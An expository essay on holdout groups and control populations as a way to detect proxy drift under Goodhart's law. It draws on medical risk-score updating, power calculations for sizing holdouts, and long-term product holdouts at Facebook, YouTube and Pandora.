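# Holdouts and Control Populations as Evidence of Proxy Drift

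## What a holdout is and what evidence it preserves

A holdout is anything people deliberately leave out of an optimisation so that they can compare the optimised part with it. A software company may keep a small share of its users on an old version of a product. A poultry breeder may let one flock mate at random while selecting the others for egg production, and a testing agency may keep some of its questions secret. People use holdouts in online experiments, animal breeding, ecology, school testing, medicine and the evaluation of AI systems, often under different names. They do so for much the same reason in each field. People who improve a number for long enough may stop improving what it stood for, and by the time they check, they may have nothing left to compare with.

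The owner of a chain of garages wants satisfied customers, but satisfaction is hard to observe, so she pays her mechanics a bonus based on their average score on a short questionnaire. Satisfaction is the target, the outcome she cares about, and the score is the proxy, the measure she optimises in its place. At first both rise, because mechanics do better repairs to earn better scores. Later the mechanics find easier ways to raise their scores, such as giving the questionnaire only to cheerful customers or mentioning that a mechanic loses money for anything below full marks. Scores keep rising while satisfaction stays where it was. Proxy drift is this gap between proxy and target, which grows as the optimisation continues. The owner cannot see it in the scores, but she could see it if she telephoned customers at random and nobody's pay depended on their answers, or if a few of her garages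 had never introduced the bonus.

The general observation is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) credits the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. (Here "target" means the proxy, the number people aim at.) In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), Strathern was writing about audits of British universities, which looked more at the institutions' provision for educating students than at the education itself.

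The strength of Goodhart's law varies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies cases with the highest M in a very basic model, M = G + ξ, where the measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, huge discrepancies dominate the top scores, and among those scores a higher M goes with a lower G. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) grades the outcomes from benign, where pushing on the proxy still serves the goal, through weak, where further pushing achieves nothing, to strong, where it does harm. Drift is therefore not inevitable, but because M is only the sum of G and ξ, finding out which outcome applies requires observing G, or something closer to it, in at least some cases.

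### How treatment changes the records

Optimisation can also remove the observations that would have exposed an error, as medical risk scores show. A risk score is a formula, fitted to past records, that estimates the probability of an event such as a stroke from facts like age and blood pressure. Doctors give patients with high scores drugs or closer follow-up, and fewer of those patients then fall ill.

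Some years later the score needs refitting, because patients and medicine have changed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* says that every such model has an expiry date, usually an implicit one. In the newest records, patients with high blood pressure did rather well because their doctors treated them. A score refitted to those records gives high blood pressure too little weight, so doctors who follow it treat such patients less, and more of them fall ill.

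Liley, Emerson and colleagues (*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, 2020) call this naive updating. They compare it to influenza vaccination. A high risk of influenza leads to mass vaccination, the risk then looks low, and a new assessment could suggest that nobody needs the vaccine. Their second example is a drug that raises the risk of emergency hospital admission. Doctors see the danger from a risk score and take patients off the drug. A new score that links the original prescriptions to the later admissions will understate the drug's harm.

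*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical example of where repeated refitting can lead. A patient has a 50% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated, and doctors treat in proportion to the assessed risk. After enough refits, the score may settle at, say, 30%. Doctors then give a milder treatment than the patient needs. The risk under that treatment is 30%, so the next refit gives 30% again.

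Suppose that the benefit of treatment is proportional to the amount given, and that doctors give half the full treatment at a score of 30% and adjust it in proportion for other scores. At the original score of 50%, they give five sixths of the full treatment, and the risk falls to about 17%. A score refitted to that outcome is 17%, so doctors treat less and the risk rises to 39%. The next refits give 24%, 34% and 27%, approaching 30%. If doctors instead give full treatment at scores of 40% or more, and proportionally less below that, the successive scores are 50%, 10%, 40%, 10%, 40%, and they keep alternating between 10% and 40%. Liley and colleagues prove the general result for scores that fit the newest records perfectly. There is one score that refitting leaves unchanged, and successive refits land on alternate sides of it. If the response to the score is steep enough, they end up alternating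 between two values.

The score would pass any routine check at 30%, because 30% of the patients it assigns that risk fall ill. Full treatment would lower the figure to 10%, but the records don't show this. Agreement with the latest records has become the proxy. The target is a true estimate of a patient's risk when no score guides treatment, and the check no longer measures it. Better statistical methods may not help. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which a better-fitting method produces a score with worse observed performance, so a hospital might reasonably but wrongly keep the old score.

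The same loop can discredit a good model or entrench a bad one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure holds. The model then appears to overestimate risk, and clinicians may stop trusting it because its warnings worked. In the paper's opposite case, a model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. A rule denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone below 10%. The patients die, and the retrained model puts the chance for such patients at zero. In this case, the missing observation is what would have happened with ECMO.

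### Why more records of the same kind do not help

A patient with characteristics x falls ill with probability f(x) under ordinary care, with no score in use, and with probability g(x) once doctors act on the score. The first score estimated f. After every hospital has adopted it, new records provide evidence only about g. If g is 10% for some group of patients, f could be 50% if treatment removes four fifths of the risk, 12.5% if it removes one fifth, or 10% if it does nothing. Another million such records would make the estimate of g more precise but would not help determine which value of f is correct.

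Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also assume that the cost of using a score rises in proportion to its mean squared error. This still does not determine f, because it gives only one equation about a population average, and f has a separate value for every kind of patient.

Patients who received a score but went untreated are a poor substitute for a holdout, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that an evaluation using all patients can suffer from outcome bias, since treatment altered the outcomes, while one using only untreated patients can suffer from selection bias. Inverse probability weighting, a common correction, gives untreated patients more weight the more likely similar patients were to be treated. It fails where a rule treats everyone above a cut-off, because there are no untreated patients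 above the cut-off to weight.

Analysts can recover f if they have extra information or make a strong assumption. If the underlying risks had not changed since before the score was introduced, the old records would still give f, but, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out, nobody would then need to refit the score. Fuller records are more promising. If a hospital records what treatment each patient received and the patient's condition afterwards, analysts can try to model the effect of treatment and work back to the risk without it. Balcarcel and colleagues note that, with observational data, such methods need strong assumptions about unmeasured confounding, roughly that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that this is often possible in medicine, finance or law, since it is hard to establish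 how much the score influenced a decision, even when someone recorded the decision.

Changes to a treatment threshold provide narrower evidence. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a 12% predicted risk, who would be treated when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Comparing such patients before and after the change isolates the effect of treatment near the threshold, but gives little guidance about someone at 50%. A hospital could also pause the intervention for a time or use the control arm of a randomised trial. Alternatively, it could dictate exactly what doctors do at each score, which would let analysts calculate the effect but take away doctors' discretion.

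The remaining option is to keep a holdout, a random set of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work through the example of ASPRE, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Women in the holdout would have no ASPRE score at their first scan. Clinicians would still give them aspirin where best practice without a score called for it, so the holdout is not an untreated group. Analysts can get f directly from these women's records, and they fit the next score to the same records.

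The women in the holdout are worse off because aspirin is targeted less accurately to those who need it. The best size for the group depends on weighing that harm against the harm of a badly fitted score for everybody else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend the holdout on the grounds that it confines the harm from inaccuracy to a few people, while the alternatives spread it over the whole population. They accept that leaving even one patient unscored would be intolerable in some settings, and that other methods may do less harm where richer data exist or the underlying risks are stable. Their argument looks sound for the general case, where risks drift and only ordinary records are available.

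A hospital that didn't keep a holdout can start one with its next patients, but this may be impossible when an optimisation has rebuilt the thing it measures. The political scientist James C. Scott describes a case in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony drew up tables for a standard tree to predict the timber revenue of state forests. Over the following decades they remade the forests to match the tables, clearing the undergrowth and planting single species, mainly Norway spruce, in rows of equal age. The first crop grew well, but it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up, so the damage became clear only after the second planting, about a century later. Scott cites an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce lowered production by 20 to 30 per cent. Foresters later set out nesting boxes and ant colonies to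 replace some of what the clearing had destroyed. Where no old stand survived on similar ground, they had no comparison that could have shown the loss as it happened, and they could not create one, because an old forest takes centuries to grow.

### Four kinds of holdout

A holdout group consists of randomly chosen people who do not receive changes that everyone else receives. The ASPRE holdout would be one, and software companies run others when they withhold product changes from some users for months. Because the members are chosen at random, any later difference between them and everyone else that is larger than chance would produce must come from the changes. The group therefore measures the combined effect of everything withheld, on any recorded outcome. It cannot show which of several changes was responsible. It also misses effects that reach its members anyway, for instance through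 a doctor who has learnt which patients the score tends to flag and treats unscored patients accordingly.

Breeders and ecologists set aside whole populations as holdouts. A control line is a breeding population that mates at random, without selection for the traits that breeders are improving elsewhere. A reserved plot is land or water that its managers leave alone, or keep under a fixed old treatment, as a baseline for the managed areas. Feed and disease vary from year to year for all the animals on a farm, so a breeder who watches only the selected line cannot tell how much of its progress is genetic. Comparing it with a control line kept under the same conditions gives a fair estimate. The main weakness of these holdouts is that there are few of them. A region may have only one reserved plot, which was not chosen at random and may have had different soil from the start. The baseline also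 changes over time, because a small control line changes by chance over the generations and a reserved plot is still exposed to a changing climate.

When test items are held out, the holdout is part of the measuring instrument rather than part of what is being optimised. A private test set contains items that examiners withhold from the builders of the systems being tested. If a system does well on published items and badly on private ones of equal difficulty, its builders have probably fitted it to the published items, knowingly or not. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists ways in which scores on an AI benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can fail to reflect ability: training data that include the items, selective reporting, and tuning towards the tastes of the raters. Secrecy addresses the first of these but only partly addresses the others. The same work also notes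 that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score cannot show how a system will perform when conditions change. This limitation applies to private items too.

An audit measure is a second measure of the same target on which no reward depends, like the garage owner's telephone calls. It lets the owner compare two readings of the same people. If the questionnaire score climbs for three years while the telephone answers stay flat, the improvement is probably confined to the questionnaire. But every garage had the bonus, so the owner cannot tell from the calls what would have happened without it. That would require garages that never had the bonus. The two measures may also diverge for harmless reasons, such as covering different things. And if neither includes a question about brake safety, the two can agree perfectly while the repairs get worse.

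### Control groups and machine-learning holdouts

A holdout group stays out of a whole series of changes and remains in place after the decisions about them are made. For its first few weeks it can look exactly like the control group of an ordinary experiment. In an ordinary experiment, a company testing a new checkout page shows the old one to half its visitors, picks the winner and gives it to everybody. The control half had already received every earlier change, so the experiment isolates the effect of the newest one, and the control group ends before slow effects appear. If a change looks beneficial in the short run but proves harmful in the long run (a sign reversal), the company will have a precise estimate with the wrong sign. In medicine, Balcarcel and colleagues note that a randomised trial of a prognostic model may take years, by which time patients and practice may have changed.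 Liley and colleagues propose a random holdout that is renewed each time the model is refitted, which works like a trial that keeps going.

Machine learning uses the term "holdout set" differently, for records that analysts set aside before fitting a model so that they can test it on cases that played no part in the fitting. This test catches a model that has merely memorised its data, but it does not catch the updating paradox. If a hospital sets aside a fifth of last year's records, doctors had already scored and treated those patients along with the rest, so a refitted score that puts the 50% patient at 30% will pass the test. The holdout that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe has to be created in advance, by deciding before a patient reaches the doctor that nobody will calculate a score. Liley and colleagues use the term in both senses within a single article. A private test set is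 closer to the machine-learning usage, but it keeps the items from the model's builders as well as from the fitting procedure.

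## Choosing the size of a holdout and counting its cost

If a holdout is too small, its owner can't tell drift from chance. A larger one makes drift easier to detect, but leaves more people without changes that would probably help them. The right size also depends on what the holdout is for. A software company usually wants to detect a difference between the holdout and everyone else, while a hospital that uses a risk score wants enough records to fit the next version of the score well.

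### The smallest difference a holdout can detect

Suppose a company has N users and holds out a share h of them at random. It compares the average of some metric, such as revenue per user, in the holdout with the average among the rest. If the metric varies between users with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is

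σ × √(1/(hN) + 1/((1 − h)N)) = σ / √(h(1 − h)N).

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a comparison of this size will detect with a given probability. By convention, that probability is 80%, and the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out for 80% of estimates to pass that mark. Adding the two gives the formula in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*, which sets the minimum detectable effect at 2.8 standard errors.

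Suppose a product has 10 million users and the withheld changes are worth 2% of revenue. The metric's standard deviation is three times its mean, as can happen when most users spend little and a few spend a lot.

| Share held out | People held out | Minimum detectable effect | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 2.7% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 500,000 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 0.53% | 1% |

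This company cannot reliably detect a difference of 0.4%, whatever the size of its holdout. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, points out that an equal split typically gives the most power, and here the smallest difference an equal split can reliably detect is 0.53%. To detect 0.4%, the company would need about 17.6 million users and would have to hold out half of them. Even with an unlimited number of other users, the holdout would need about 4.4 million people.

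The 1% holdout is the cheapest in the table, but it has only a 55% chance of giving a significant result if the changes really are worth 2%. The 5% holdout has a chance above 99%, and a holdout of about 1.8% would reach the conventional 80%. If the 1% holdout gave an estimate of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.9% either way, so the company could not conclude that its changes had failed to help.

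The number of people held out matters more than the share. With the same metric, a 1% holdout can detect a difference as small as 8.4% at a company with a million users and 0.27% at one with a billion. Spotify says holdouts commonly include 1% to 5% of users, and Optimizely, which sells software for online experiments, says they typically include up to 5% of traffic. Spotify adds that the right size depends on the user base, and that 1% allows "directional monitoring" with limited statistical power.

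To look for proxy drift, the company has to do this calculation for the target, which is often harder to measure precisely than the proxy. Suppose the proxy is time spent in the app and the target is keeping subscribers, of whom 2% cancel in a given month. Cancellation is a yes-or-no outcome, and at a 2% rate its standard deviation is seven times its mean. A 5% holdout of 10 million subscribers can then detect a relative change of about 2.8%, such as a rise in cancellations from 2% to 2.06%. If the company chose the holdout's size using the less variable proxy, the holdout would be large enough to confirm the proxy's gains but too small to detect a modest loss in the target.

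A company can hold out fewer users if it measures the outcome more precisely. The σ in the formula is the variation that remains after analysts adjust for what they know about each user. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that runs field trials, recommends measuring the outcome before the experiment starts as the most effective way to reduce σ. If last year's spending has a correlation of 0.7 with this year's, adjusting for it removes 49% of the variance. With a 5% holdout, the company can then detect a difference as small as 0.87%, rather than 1.2%, and a difference of 0.4% becomes detectable if it holds out about 34% of its users. The gain probably shrinks in a holdout that lasts for years, because old spending predicts new spending less well over time.

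All these figures assume that the changes do not affect the holdout. If its members receive part of the effect anyway, the difference between the groups shrinks and the holdout needs more people to detect it.

### The size that minimises total harm

The power calculation shows what a given holdout can detect, but somebody still has to decide how much detection is worth. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues avoid that judgement for risk scores, because there a larger holdout has a measurable benefit, a more accurate score for everyone else. They write the total expected cost as

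ℓ(n) = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n).

N is the number of patients in one period between refits of the score, and n is the number held out. The constant k₁ is the expected cost for a patient without a score, for instance the probability of falling ill under ordinary care. The function k₂(n) is the expected cost for a patient whose doctor uses a score fitted to n held-out patients. The holdout's total cost is k₁·n, and the total for everyone else is k₂(n)·(N − n). The two groups belong to different periods, because patients held out late in one period supply the data for the next period's score. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the next period also has N − n scored patients.

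Four assumptions guarantee a best size somewhere between zero and N:

- The care of unscored patients does not depend on how many of them there are, so k₁ stays constant.
- More records make the score more useful, so k₂(n) falls as n grows.
- Each additional record helps less than the one before.
- A score fitted to very few records does more harm than having no score, while a score fitted to enough records does better. Call the break-even number M.

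Moving one more patient into the holdout denies that patient the benefit of the score, k₁ − k₂(n), but slightly lowers k₂ for patients outside the holdout. When n is small, k₂ falls steeply and nearly everyone benefits, so the move is worthwhile. When n is close to N, almost nobody is left to benefit. As n rises, the loss grows and the gain shrinks, so they are equal at only one value of n. That value is always above M, because below M the hospital would do better to give everyone ordinary care.

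The assumption about k₁ can fail if doctors treat unscored patients using what they have learned from the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning each doctor to only scored or only unscored patients, where this is ethical. They are not greatly worried, because a lasting change in doctors' habits can count as part of the drift that the next score has to capture.

In the simplest case, using an imperfect score instead of a perfect one causes a loss of A/n per person, where A is a constant and n is the size of the holdout. If k₁, the loss per person held out, is measured against the same perfect score, the best holdout size for a population of N is √(AN/k₁). A population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large, so the share held out halves. A national health service can therefore hold out a much smaller fraction of its patients than a single hospital can.

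### The pre-eclampsia example

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the formula to ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score. They imagine a region of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a refit every five years, which makes N about 400,000. Cost is the number of pre-eclampsia cases, and doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women they judge to be at highest risk.

To calculate k₁, they need to know how well doctors pick out that 10% without the score. They use a study of British and American guidelines in which 239 of 8,775 women developed the condition. From it, they estimate that the guidelines would place about 20% of those cases in the top tenth, which implies an untreated risk of about 5.39% in the top tenth and 2.39% in the rest. If aspirin reduces the risk by 63%, k₁ is 0.9 × 0.0239 + 0.1 × 0.0539 × 0.37, or about 0.0235.

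The curve k₂(n) is harder to obtain, because the original ASPRE records are not public. In *ASPRE example*, a worked guide to their software, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) simulated nearly 59,000 women from published statistics. They used a rescaled version of the ASPRE formula as the true risk. They then estimated the cost of scores fitted to samples of various sizes and drew a curve of the form k₂(n) = a·n^(−b) + c through the results. The constant c is the risk that remains however many records the score is fitted to.

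In the version published in 2025, this method gives a best size of 12,684 women (90% confidence interval 10,811 to 14,556), with 8,177 expected cases over five years. A second method, which lets the cost curve depart from its assumed form where the estimates suggest it should, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The 2023 preprint by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used the first method and gave 10,271 women (8,103 to 12,438) and 8,172 cases, and the software guide still lists those figures. The published recommendation is a holdout of around 12,000 pregnancies, about 3% of the women, taken late in the five years so that the records are recent.

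A woman in the holdout has an estimated risk of 2.354%, against 2.034% for a woman with a score. Across 12,684 women the difference comes to about 41 additional cases in five years. The software guide prints the values of a, b and c behind the 10,271 figure, so one can work out the cost of other choices:

| Women held out | Expected cases over five years |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses a score | 9,415 |
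| 1,000 | 8,404 |
| 5,000 | 8,189 |
| 10,271 | 8,172 |
| 20,000 | 8,187 |
| 40,000 | 8,243 |

The cost barely changes across a wide range of holdout sizes, so the difference between 10,271 and 13,313 hardly matters. The preprint recommends erring on the large side, because the cost rises at most linearly above the best size and can rise faster below it. On this curve, a holdout that is 5,271 women too small adds about 17 cases, while one that is 5,271 too large adds about 6. The advice is weaker when the error is proportional, since halving the holdout and doubling it each add about 16 cases. Only very small holdouts carry a severe penalty, and holding out everybody is no worse than having no score.

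The inputs are less certain than the flat curve might suggest. The published paper gives k₁ as 0.0235 and later as 0.02, while the preprint gives 0.0235 and 0.022. The reported risk of 2.354% matches the larger value. On the software guide's curve, a k₁ of 0.022 would raise the best holdout size to about 14,400. A k₁ of 0.02 would make the score useless, because k₂(n) never falls below about 0.0203, however large the holdout. The simulated data may also overstate the score's performance, since real risks need not follow the ASPRE formula. The example demonstrates the method well enough, but a health service would need its own records before adopting that holdout size.

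The best size for refitting may also be too small for detection. Suppose the region held out 12,684 women and compared their rate of pre-eclampsia with that of the other 387,316. The minimum detectable effect would be about 0.38 percentage points, more than the expected difference of 0.32, and the comparison would have roughly a 65% chance of showing that the score helped. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 18,000 women. On the curve above, this would add only about a dozen cases to the minimum, so a health service that wants both to refit the score well and to check whether it helps has reason to choose the larger size.

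A software company can't easily use the formula because it would need its own version of k₂(n), showing how much its decisions improve as the holdout grows. That improvement depends on whether managers would reverse a change after seeing a bad result, which can't be determined from a learning curve.

### How the cost grows with the population

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also ask whether a holdout is worth having, comparing it with never refitting, with naive updating (which makes a score underestimate the risks it has helped to reduce), and with any other method that leaves the score somewhat wrong on average no matter how many records it uses. In this comparison, cost means the excess over what doctors could achieve with perfect knowledge of each patient's risk without a score.

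With a holdout, this cost has three parts. Let δ be the time between refits. The number of refits over a fixed number of years is proportional to 1/δ, and each needs n people without a score, so the first part is proportional to n/δ. The score's estimation error affects everyone else and shrinks as 1/n, so the second part is proportional to N/n. Each score also becomes outdated before the next refit, which adds a third part proportional to δN.

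If n grows as N^(1/3) and δ shrinks as N^(−1/3), all three parts grow as N^(2/3). With a population a thousand times larger, the health service would hold out ten times as many people at each refit and refit ten times as often. Total cost would be about a hundred times larger, so the cost per person would fall to about a tenth. Under the alternatives, total cost grows at least in proportion to N, because their error includes a bias that more records do not remove, and this keeps the average cost per person above some minimum.

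The contrast depends on refitting more often as the population grows. If the interval is fixed, as in the five-year plan for ASPRE, the cost of outdated scores is proportional to N, so the total cost grows linearly even with a holdout. The best n then grows as √N. The holdout still costs less than the alternatives, but its cost grows at the same rate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare each strategy with an imaginary one that refits on the same schedule and observes, at no cost to anyone, what the risks would be without a score. As N grows, the ratio of the holdout's cost to the cost of this ideal approaches one, while the ratio for the alternatives stays above one.

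Very frequent refits are unlikely in practice. Doctors take the ASPRE measurements early in pregnancy and may wait months for the outcome. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also report that the European Union requires new approval for every update to a risk model. The N^(2/3) result is best read as a limit that a very large health service might approach for conditions with quick outcomes.

The theorems also depend on several other assumptions. The true risks must drift gradually. If they jump, as after a sudden disaster, no score fitted beforehand will do well. The estimation error must fall towards zero as 1/n. If the model has the wrong form, its error stops falling at some positive level, and cost grows linearly even with a holdout. The harm from a score must rise with its mean squared error, though not in exact proportion, and going without a score must have a finite cost. Haidar-Wehbe and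 colleagues argue, without proof, that the holdout would still tend to do best in large populations if most of these conditions held only roughly.

### Costs outside the formula

ℓ(n) counts harm to patients, or whatever else the user defines as a cost per person. It leaves out most of the work of keeping a holdout. O’Reilly's *Understanding the Cost of Long-Term Holdbacks* points to the expense of maintaining several versions of a product and the mistakes that engineers easily make when managing several codebases.

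Much of this work concerns feature flags, switches in the code that determine which users get a feature. A company normally deletes a flag and the old code behind it after launching the feature. With a holdout it has to keep both, often for a quarter or more according to Datadog, which sells monitoring and experimentation software. GrowthBook, another vendor, describes a schedule in which teams add features to a holdout for six months and measure the combined effect in the following quarter. On this schedule, a holdout that opens in January keeps old code in use until the end of September. The next one opens in July, so engineers maintain two holdouts for three months.

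Staff also have to agree on what the holdout covers, watch it for faults and analyse the result. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* warns that a team that gets a holdout wrong has to discard it and wait three or six months to try again. It therefore advises keeping the design simple. It also advises generally leaving out bug fixes and infrastructure changes, because supporting the old system can take more effort than the measurement is worth.

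A hospital has similar costs because it needs a way to keep the score from appearing for some patients and has to follow those patients until it knows their outcomes. Choosing the size of the holdout can also be expensive. The most direct way to measure k₂(n) is to give some patients scores deliberately fitted to fewer records, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call "ethically tenuous and expensive". Asking experts to estimate k₂(n) is cheaper but less reliable.

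Most of these costs depend little on n. Maintaining an old version of a product for 1% of users takes about as much engineering as maintaining it for 5%. Adding a fixed cost to ℓ(n) doesn't change the best size, but it can make the holdout not worth having. In the earlier example, a company with annual revenue of $100 million forgoes about $100,000 a year with a 5% holdout. Employing one engineer to maintain the old code could cost as much. Cutting the holdout to 1% would reduce the forgone revenue, but it would also remove most of the holdout's statistical power and leave the engineer's work unchanged.

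Datadog notes that a larger holdout leaves fewer users for the company's ordinary experiments. With a 5% holdout, those experiments need only about 5% more time to collect the same number of users. The loss is more serious for small companies, which need larger holdouts. With a million users and the same metric as before, detecting a 2% difference takes a holdout of about 23%, compared with 1.8% at ten million users. The small company gives up nearly 0.5% of its revenue and almost a quarter of the users available for other tests, and its engineers still have to maintain the old version.

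## Withholding product changes from a group of users

Most of the published evidence on holdout groups comes from a few large consumer platforms, which have enough users to withhold changes from some of them and need longer comparisons because their ordinary experiments are short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but the companies judge themselves on results over a quarter or a year. They usually extrapolate from the short experiment, and only a longer comparison can show whether the extrapolation was right.

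### Running the comparison

The company assigns users to the holdout at random before the changes begin. Pandora, an American internet radio service, did this with a hash function, which turns each user's ID into a number that looks random but never changes. In its 21-month experiment, described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024), listeners stayed in the same group throughout, and new listeners were assigned by the same rule. Pandora also gave the function a code that no other experiment had used, so a listener's group did not depend on their groups in earlier tests.

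Next, the company decides what to withhold. In a long test of a single change, it withholds only that change from the holdout group, so repeated measurements show whether the effect grows or fades. In a cumulative holdout, it withholds every new change, or every new change to one part of the product, and can measure only the combined effect.

The company should also write down in advance which outcomes it will compare and when, because a team that picks the date afterwards may be able to choose whether it reports a significant effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft experiment on msn.com that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. The estimated effect on total clicks was statistically significant on the first day, lost significance over the next few days and regained it on the last.

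Whether a holdout can detect proxy drift depends on the outcome it tracks. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish the metrics that platforms use to make launch decisions, measured in tests of one or two weeks, from those they use as team goals, measured against a holdout over six to twelve months. Both groups include impressions, the number of items users see. A holdout that tracks only impressions can show that a gain in the proxy lasted, but not that users are better off. Basing a team's goal on the holdout comparison also gives the team a reason to optimise whichever outcome the holdout tracks.

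On the reading date, the company compares everyone it assigned, including people who have stopped using the product, because leaving them out would hide the most serious harm. Goli and colleagues therefore measured both whether people listened to Pandora at all in the final month and how many hours they listened. Sadeghi and colleagues similarly warn that the users who appear on the most days are probably the most loyal, so a trend among them may not hold for anyone else.

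### Why the gains of winning tests do not add up

Without a cumulative holdout, a company might estimate its progress by adding up the measured gains from the changes it launched. This total is usually too high, partly because of luck. Suppose a company tests 200 changes that do nothing, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5%. By chance, about five tests will show a statistically significant gain, averaging about 1.2%. If the company launches those five changes, it will record a total gain of nearly 6%, although its product is no better.

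Choosing the winners inflates their recorded gains even when the changes have real effects. If the true effects vary around zero as much as the errors do, and both follow a normal distribution, luck accounts on average for half of each winner's recorded gain. The true total is then, on average, half the sum of those gains. A company can remove this bias by splitting each test's users at random, choosing the winner with one half and measuring its gain with the other. Netflix has studied the related problem of estimating the cumulative returns to a launch rule, such as always launching the version with the largest significant gain on a given proxy. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) applies the method to 123 past Netflix tests. The results led the company to adopt a new proxy.

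The sum of separate test results can also be too high because features compete for users' time. Suppose a music service tests a row of podcasts and a row of videos in the same month, each on 5% of users, so that hardly anyone sees both. Each row alone adds four minutes of use a day, so the test results sum to eight, but the two rows together add only five. If the company tested the videos after launching the podcasts, the second test would show a gain of one minute and the sum would be correct. Testing in sequence therefore accounts for immediate overlap, but not for effects that fade or build up after each test ends.

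Some analysts reduce the total of the individual effects to allow for luck and overlap. GrowthBook's *Holdout Experiments* says that these adjusted totals still often overstate or misstate the combined effect. A cumulative holdout measures the combined effect directly by comparing the whole new product with the whole old one. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* says that the company's holdouts have revealed cases where individually positive changes had a negative combined effect over several months. Such cases would be the clearest kind of evidence for cumulative drift. But the claim is plausible rather than established, because Spotify sells experimentation software and does not identify the changes or give the size of the loss.

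### Cases where the early reading misled

The best-documented reversals come from long tests of a single change or a group of related changes. Facebook's formula for ordering posts in a user's feed includes predictions of what the user will click on or share, as well as "quality terms" that push down material such as clickbait. Facebook used fewer quality terms for a random group of users, called the "minimal integrity holdout". Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active by most metrics after one month, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but less active overall after two years.

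If Facebook had relied on the first month's results, it would have had reason to remove the quality terms for everyone. The largest early effect came from switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. People apparently looked at more of this material at first and lost interest in the service later. The two-year result is less well documented than the one-month figure, which comes from an internal Facebook document. It comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues don't give its size.

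Facebook found a similar pattern when it sent some users only the few notifications most relevant to them. Use of the service fell at first, when a normal test would have ended, but Facebook continued the test for a year. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that reproduces part of the company's account, says that use recovered "little by little" until the group with fewer notifications was using Facebook more. Meta attributes this to people choosing to open the app more often when they were interrupted less. The published extract gives no figures, so it supports the claim that the effect reversed but can't be used to estimate the size of the benefit.

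YouTube's reversal appeared sooner. The company lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", and after three weeks watch time was down by 0.5%. By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from the YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow, whom the investor John Doerr quotes in a book on management. Goodrow was describing his own company's success, and the figures have no published error margins.

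Pandora's experiment is much better documented, and its effect grew without changing sign. Between June 2014 and April 2016, the company varied the number of ads that almost 35 million listeners heard. Listeners had three, four or six interruptions an hour, each with one ad, two ads, or one and two alternately. Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% stayed on the existing schedule of four interruptions averaging 1.5 ads. The heaviest schedule allowed four times as many ads as the lightest but delivered only a little more than twice as many, partly because Pandora often had no suitable ad to play. The experiment covered only the mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening.

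Goli and colleagues used the random assignment to isolate the effect of the ads listeners actually heard. With more ads, people listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to be listening at all in the final month. The effect over 21 months was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have shown.

An effect that triples can reverse a decision without changing sign itself. Suppose a service plays 10% more ads per hour and listening falls by 4% in the first month. The number of ads heard rises by 5.6%, so the change looks profitable. If the fall in listening eventually triples to 12%, the number of ads heard drops by 3.2%. (These figures are invented, and Pandora's own calculation would be more complicated, because heavier advertising also led more listeners to buy ad-free subscriptions.)

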